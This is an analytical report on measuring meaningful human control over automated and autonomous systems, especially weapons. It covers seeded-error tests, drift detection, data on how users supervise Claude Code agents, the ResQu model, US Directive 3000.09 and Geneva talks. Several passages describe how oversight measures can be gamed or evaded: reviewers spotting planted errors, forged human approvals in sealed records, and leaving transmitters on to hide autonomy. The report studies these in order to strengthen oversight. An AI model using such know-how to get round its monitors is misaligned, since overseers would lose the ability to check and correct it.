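Seeded tests, which plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, work only if people agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that invites four of ten men but only three of ten women to a job interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, but reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether that is unfair, which makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer who accepts the result is biased towards the machine. An army could test reviewers with a school wrongly labelled as a barracks, but it would have more trouble testing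 them with an attack that causes excessive civilian harm, because officers and lawyers may disagree about what is excessive.

### Detecting a change over time

A single measurement can't show that control is weakening. A cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed for factory quality control in the 1950s, adds up small departures from a baseline until the total is too large to ignore. To detect a fall in the override rate, calculate each week

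new total = old total + baseline − this week's rate − allowance,

and replace any negative result with zero. The allowance stops minor fluctuations from accumulating. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a chosen level.

Take a baseline of 6 percent, an allowance of 1 and an alarm level of 5.

| Week | Override rate (%) | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 6 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
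| 2 | 5 | 0 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 6 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 + 6 − 2 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 + 6 − 1 − 1 = 8 | 8 |

The alarm sounds in week six. The total was last zero in week three, which suggests that the change began in week four. A simple rule such as "investigate any rate below 3 percent" would have triggered a week earlier here, but it would miss a smaller lasting change. If the rate settled at 4 percent, that rule would never trigger, while the total would grow by one each week and set off the alarm in the sixth week.

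The test's settings have to suit the amount of data. With only 100 decisions a week, a true rate of 6 percent will often be measured as 4 or 8 percent by chance, so this test would produce frequent false alarms. With 10,000 decisions, chance usually moves the measured rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

The alarm shows that the override rate has changed, but not why. Reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or a software update may have removed most of the errors they used to catch. Easier cases, new staff or a longer form for each rejection could also lower the rate. A second cumulative-sum test, run on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, can help narrow down the cause. If overrides fall while that share stays the same, the machine or its cases have probably changed. If both fall, the reviewers are the more likely cause.

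### Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

A change in one indicator may also mean that people are supervising differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something went wrong.

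People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. People with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

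Experienced users approve far fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt almost twice as often, so either measure alone would lead to the opposite conclusion about how much they supervise. Anthropic thinks users move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which fits both figures. If new users approve most requests by reflex, they may lose little control when they stop approving each step.

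But people also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 percent supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7 percent came from people who already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

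Interventions by Anthropic's own staff instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent improved or because they paid less attention. These figures don't show how many of the agent's mistakes people missed. To measure that, Anthropic would have to plant errors in sessions that run with automatic approval and count how often users interrupt in time.

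Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because users can run the code and undo most mistakes. The finding is therefore weaker support for replacing approval with monitoring when actions can't be reversed.

### Criteria for meaningful human control

Some of these indicators could test whether a system meets standards proposed by arms-control experts. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, lists five necessary conditions for human control of weapons. The table adds a possible measurement for each condition, since Sharkey does not supply any.

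| Condition for the commander or operator | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack | Pause an exercise and ask what is there |
| Ability to notice and react to changes since planning | Change the scene during an exercise |
| Active mental participation in the attack | Planted errors |
| Enough time to deliberate on the target and the expected harm | Time margin |
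| A means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack | Late-stop tests |

Sharkey also judges the design itself, on a five-level scale. A design meets the standard if a person deliberates before starting any attack, and one in which the person chooses from a machine's list of targets may be acceptable if there is time to deliberate. Sharkey rejects a design in which the machine selects one target and a person approves it, because of automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles made significantly less accurate decisions when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

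Inspectors can apply a design rule of this kind before anyone uses the weapon. But it rejects every consent system, including one whose reviewers catch nearly all planted errors, and it could accept a list that officers barely read. Measured performance seems a better basis for judging a particular unit, while the design rule is more useful when nobody can test the people.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules that set how much control a person must have based on the mission, the location and how the weapon performs its task. These rules would allow a ship's missile defences more automation than a drone over a city, but they also give governments room to argue about which rule applies.

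Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a supervisor must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and intend to do the job properly. Technical tests tend to overlook the last condition. A reviewer whose superiors want more targets may meet the first three conditions but lack the intention to review properly.

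The UK regulator's draft guidance covers civilian decisions such as hiring and lending. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer needs the relevant data, the training to understand the system and the authority to change the decision, and must act before the decision takes effect. The organisation should record what the reviewer did. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Under this standard, checking a sample of the names on a list would not count as reviewing everyone on it.

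*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes another approach, based on responsibility. It describes two conditions: the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and that behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The operational indicators don't cover tracing, which requires records of who chose each threshold and setting.

### Calculating the person's share

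Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a single number for human influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has none. For a system that classifies objects and a person who decides what to do about them, the formula is

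person's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The share is zero if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 100 percent if the person's actions are independent of the machine.

Suppose software labels half of 10,000 objects as targets, and the operator follows every label except 12 of the target labels. In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator's share of responsibility is then about 1.2 percent. They conclude that people with a major formal role often have a low share, which is how nominal control would appear in the model.

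The formula needs data on the objects the software cleared as well as those it flagged. If a log contains only recommendations to attack, the machine's output never varies, so it can't explain any of the variation in the person's decisions. The formula then gives the person a share of 100 percent if the person rejects even one of them. The model also assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, which is unrealistic in a war.

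A more serious problem is that the number measures how much influence the operator had, not whether it helped. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) showed that the problem also arises in practice. Sixty students sorted rectangles into long and short ones, as if checking factory products for defects, with help from a red or green light. When the task was hard for the students and the light was accurate, their best strategy would have given them a share of 12 percent. They took 46 percent, and did worse than if they had obeyed the light. Requiring a larger human share in that situation would have led to more mistakes.

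### When people learn to satisfy the measure

Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to improve the number instead of the work. Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to override 5 percent of recommendations because an audit found that 5 percent are wrong. A reviewer can comply by overriding 500 out of 10,000 at random. On average, this catches 25 of the 500 errors and overrides 475 correct recommendations. The override rate matches the error rate, but the reviewer still misses 95 percent of the errors.

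A minimum viewing time has the same weakness, since a reviewer can leave the screen open without reading it. Tesla drivers learned to satisfy hand sensors without watching the road, and even drivers whose eyes are on the road can miss a hazard.

Seeded tests are harder to pass without doing the work, but people can learn to recognise the seeds. Some airport screeners say they can spot planted images because the images look artificial. Scores rose over four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from seeing the same images repeatedly. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

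The tests are worth keeping despite this objection, but they need protection from gaming. The airport's scores still predicted results in covert tests, even though the images were familiar and the screeners knew they were being measured. An organisation can make gaming harder by basing planted errors on real mistakes, replacing them often and having outsiders choose them. It should also run occasional covert tests with a different method. If scores on planted errors rise while covert results stay flat, reviewers are probably learning to recognise the planted errors.

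The owner can also game the measure by planting obvious errors or testing only the best reviewers. Anyone who relies on the results should know who chose the errors, how hard they were to spot and which reviewers took part.

### Ranking the indicators

This ranking puts the indicators that reveal the most about a person's real influence, and are hardest to satisfy without it, near the top.

1. **Planted errors caught, with the rate of false rejections.** This tests whether the reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones.
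2. **Late-stop tests.** If a stop no longer changes the outcome, nobody controls the rest of the task, however attentive they are.
3. **The outcome if the person does nothing.** A test run can quickly distinguish consent from a veto, but can't show whether the consent is considered.
4. **Time margin in difficult cases.** A negative margin rules out effective intervention, while a positive one only makes it possible.
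5. **Unannounced manual takeovers.** These matter most where the machine can't simply stop.
6. **The content of human inputs.** A good log shows what people changed, though not what they should have changed.
7. **Workload.** A high figure is a warning, but a low one may mean that reviewers are skimming or have too little to do.
8. **Override rate.** It is most useful for spotting a change, and should never stand alone.

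Planted errors are listed as a separate measurement, which brings the total to eight. An attack drone on its final approach doesn't produce a stream of recommendations in which to plant errors, so the late-stop test comes first for such drones.

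## Military rules on human control and how compliance could be checked

An army can run these tests on its own crews, but foreign governments and investigators usually can't. They have to rely on the rules that armies accept and on whatever evidence a weapon leaves. Most of the rules concern a weapon's design and who approves it, so an army can follow them while its operators gradually do less.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

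The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive also requires an interface trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do. As War on the Rocks points out, the directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

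Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. Because the second definition, unlike the first, depends on intended use rather than capability, a drone whose software can choose targets could escape the strictest review if the military intended to use it only with a pilot.

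For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, its operator must select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not just a type of tank. A drone that flies itself into a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any truck in an area is autonomous. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

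In the United States, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so it would be harder for the United States to treat real strikes as tests, as Ukraine did in Crimea. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the reviewing officials can request a waiver.

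Outsiders can't tell how much the review matters in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had met the criteria or some had received waivers. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed under the new text.

### Updates after approval

A review before purchase covers the software that exists at the time. A later update can add a category of target or shorten the time a person has to veto an attack, without changing the weapon's appearance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but governments can disagree about when an update makes a weapon new. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews of modifications.

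The directive also requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Scharre calls this addition especially important. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new text as a whole had not radically changed the 2012 policy or fixed many of its weaknesses. Scharre is right that the rule on updates is an improvement, but it doesn't cover many gradual changes.

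| Gradual change | New senior review under the 2023 directive? |
|---|---|
| An update lets a piloted drone choose its own targets | Yes, if the military intends to use that function |
| Small updates keep extending the distance at which software recognises targets | Only for a weapon approved as autonomous, and only if the total change is substantial |
| A missile defence crew goes from approving launches to vetoing them | Probably not |
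| One operator oversees more drones | Not for that reason alone |
| Officers spend less time on each proposed target | No |
| Staff lower the threshold for a list of suspected fighters | Probably not, because the list isn't clearly a weapon |

The missile defence entry is "probably not" because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit that description. The exemption would therefore cover the only weapon in the seven cases that clearly went from human approval to human veto.

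The directive compares a modified weapon with the version that officials approved, so a series of small updates should count together. If seven updates each extend a drone's recognition distance by 10 percent, no single update looks important, but together they nearly double the distance (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). This comparison works only if someone keeps the original figures and tracks the total change.

Other provisions apply after approval. Testers must check that updates have not degraded critical safety features, and officials must confirm before fielding that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. But the monitoring is meant to catch failures, so it may miss an operator who approves everything, since that doesn't cause the weapon to malfunction.

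Faster software development will make it harder for any review to keep up. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. That guidance may or may not cover weapons, but a team that released a new version every week would produce about 13 during a three-month review. A more practical rule would allow routine fixes without a new review but require one whenever an update changed who selects the target, what counts as a target, or how long a person has to intervene.

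### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive, but that review won't necessarily detect a change in any particular weapon.

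The memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software that recommends targets. His concerns are reasonable given the deadline and the memorandum's wording, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they were justified without seeing the new text.

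The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help track updates, since it should leave a record of suppliers' changes, though not of the military's own changes to how it uses the software.

### The Geneva talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described the draft text before the November 2026 review conference as a possible basis for a future agreement. 2025 versions of that draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

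Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for resisting stronger language.

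Even if countries adopted the 2025 wording, it might miss a gradual shift. It would cover a drone once it began choosing its own targets, but it would not clearly cover a targeting cell whose officers approve every name on a list after a few seconds, because a person still intervenes. Both critics and defenders of such a cell could cite the phrase "context-appropriate".

### The Red Cross position

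The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants human control over a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. In 2021, it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and on those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present and a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

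These limits are easier to check than "appropriate" judgement. If a rule confines a weapon to a stretch of open sea for one hour, an update that allows two hours breaks it, even if the code barely changes. The ICRC also wants to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude a petrol station's propane tanks. But its definition of an autonomous weapon, like the Geneva draft's, depends on the machine selecting the target, so an army can avoid the limits by having a person approve targets, even if that person rejects almost none.

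### The US and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

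A gradual shift would never clearly break these commitments, because neither government has said how much human involvement is enough. A Patriot operator with a few seconds to veto a launch is involved in the decision, and so is an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds. The commitments may still have diplomatic value, since each government can now ask the other what it means by control.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

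Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British drone policy. The organisation called for such control over individual attacks. It considers a general decision to deploy a weapon insufficient, because the person who makes it may know nothing about the people and places the weapon will hit.

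The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) points out that the 2013 paper used the term in two ways. In one passage it was a standard for each attack, and in another it helped define which weapons to ban. A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General made the term more specific by collecting governments' views of what people need:

- enough information about the weapon and the situation
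- the ability to exercise the judgement that the laws of war require
- the power to limit tasks and targets
- the power to limit the duration, area and scale of use
- the ability to change the mission
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon

A drone that nobody can contact after launch clearly fails the last two items on the list. A veto window that shrinks from a minute to five seconds is harder to judge, because the operator can still interrupt the weapon in principle. To catch that change, the list would need to include a minimum time margin, measured on difficult cases.

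Some governments want human control at every stage, including design and development. Such a rule would recognise the influence of people who set limits in advance, as a Mars rover's planners do, or who choose a threshold like Lavender's. But it could also let everyone blame someone else for mistakes. Designers may expect operators to catch mistakes, while operators assume that designers have already removed them. The rule should therefore name who is responsible for each decision and what that person can still change.

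The United States objects to the term "meaningful human control". It argues that focusing on control would obscure the real problems, and that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation because computers perform some functions better than people. Good evidence supports the second point, since a human supervisor can add more errors than they remove. But the phrase the United States prefers, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is at least as vague.

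In the Lieber Institute article, Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, thinks the term works better as a guide for legal reviews and design rules than as a battlefield standard. Using it this way would make it easier to apply, but would move the test away from the stage when operators gradually stop checking.

### Whether rules should cover targeting software

The directive covers only weapon systems, including munitions that select targets automatically. Software that assembles a target list may therefore fall outside it, even if the list largely determines whom the army attacks.

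CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The term would then mean any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a drone or directs a whole force. The paper argues that where the software runs shouldn't matter, because the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does.

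This would close an important gap, because an army could otherwise keep every drone simple and have a central computer make the decisions. Inspectors would then find no autonomous weapon, even though no person had chosen any of the targets.

The proposal is less clear about systems such as Maven and Lavender. Because people approve the targets, neither fits a definition limited to systems that act without further intervention. But Bondar and Mande write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include both. Read literally, that might also include software that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower rule could cover any software that nominates, ranks or assigns targets, even when a person gives final approval.

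Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions. A broader definition would subject the software to the same testing and approval as the weapon. It wouldn't necessarily mean more restraint, since Bondar and Mande want the change partly so that the United States can field such software faster.

### Why inspecting the hardware is not enough

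Inspectors can count missiles, but two identical Bumblebee drones in a warehouse might operate under different rules, one with a pilot and one without. Inspectors could check that a drone's software matches an approved version, but the drone's owner could load another version after they left.

An inspection can sometimes rule out autonomy. If a drone has no computer able to analyse video and no link to one elsewhere, it can't choose targets by sight. This test becomes less useful as more ordinary drones carry powerful computers for navigation. Outsiders then have to look at how the weapon behaves in use.

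| Sign | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No radio equipment in the wreckage | Nobody could steer by radio | Optical fibre, or a preset route |
| No radio emissions in flight | No live video reached a pilot by radio | The same, or sensors missed the signal |
| Target categories in captured software | The drone could recognise those objects | The function was switched off |
| Far more drones in the air than pilots | Most had no continuous pilot | Preset routes, or pilots elsewhere |
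| Accurate attacks under heavy jamming | Onboard guidance | Optical fibre, preset coordinates, or a target marked earlier |

Each sign is ambiguous alone, but together they can rule out most alternatives. Suppose drones keep hitting moving trucks deep inside a jammed area. Preset coordinates can't explain this, because the trucks move. If investigators also find no fibre-optic cable, the drones probably steered themselves at the end of the flight. A pilot might still have marked the trucks before the jamming began, but if it began before the trucks came into view, software most likely chose them. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia provided several of these signs but no record of the drone's final target selection.

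The number of pilots in a unit roughly limits how many piloted drone missions it can fly. CSIS reports that a typical first-person-view drone strike by either side in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone. If a unit has 40 pilots and each piloted flight takes 20 minutes, it can fly at most 120 piloted missions an hour. If observers count 600 in an hour, at least 480 flew without a pilot controlling them throughout. This calculation can't show whether software chose the targets or people entered coordinates beforehand, and the estimate of 480 would be too high if the observers missed pilots in another city.

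Radio emissions don't prove that a person was in control, because a drone that transmits throughout its flight may still choose its own target while a person only watches. An army that wanted to hide full autonomy could leave the transmitter on.

Outsiders have even less evidence about targeting software, because it leaves no wreckage. They can count strikes, interview officers and examine mistakes, but they need the army's own records to find out how long a reviewer spent on a particular target.

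### Sealed engagement records

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists from the same arms-control group as Sharkey, proposed a way to preserve such records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, a state would record what the operator saw and ordered. It would keep the record secret but seal it with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.

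An international body could hold the codes. If it later questioned an attack, the state would produce the record, and inspectors would recalculate the code from it. A match with the stored code would show that nobody had altered the record since the state sealed it.

Armies would object that the records reveal what their sensors can see, how their crews work and where their units were. Sealing reduces this problem, because the state hands over only a code until someone questions an attack. Inspectors could also view the record on the state's own premises. If the state sealed the video, commands and location separately, it could show one part and withhold the others. But a government may refuse even this limited access during a war, when the evidence matters most.

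Forgery is a harder problem because a hash shows that a record has not changed since the state sealed it, not that the record was true. An army could let software choose a target, then add a fake human approval before sealing the record. If states had to submit the hash within minutes, they would have little time to invent a record by hand, but software could produce false approvals automatically.

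Outside evidence makes forgery riskier. A bystander's video may contradict the recorded scene. If the record shows a radio command sent ten seconds before impact, another country's sensors may have detected no transmission at that time. The radio check works best for drones, because an approval typed into a computer at headquarters gives outsiders no signal to compare with the record.

A state could also leave an attack out of its records. To detect this, inspectors would need their own list of attacks, drawn from satellite pictures, wreckage and witnesses. If 5 percent of the attacks on that list had no valid record and inspectors checked 60 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such attack. The state could still deny carrying it out.

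A genuine record may show only that someone pressed a button. For targeting software, a useful record would also include what was on the screen, how long the target was open, the software version and the threshold in force. Investigators could then see when an update or a new setting changed the operator's role, even if no official thought the change important enough to review.
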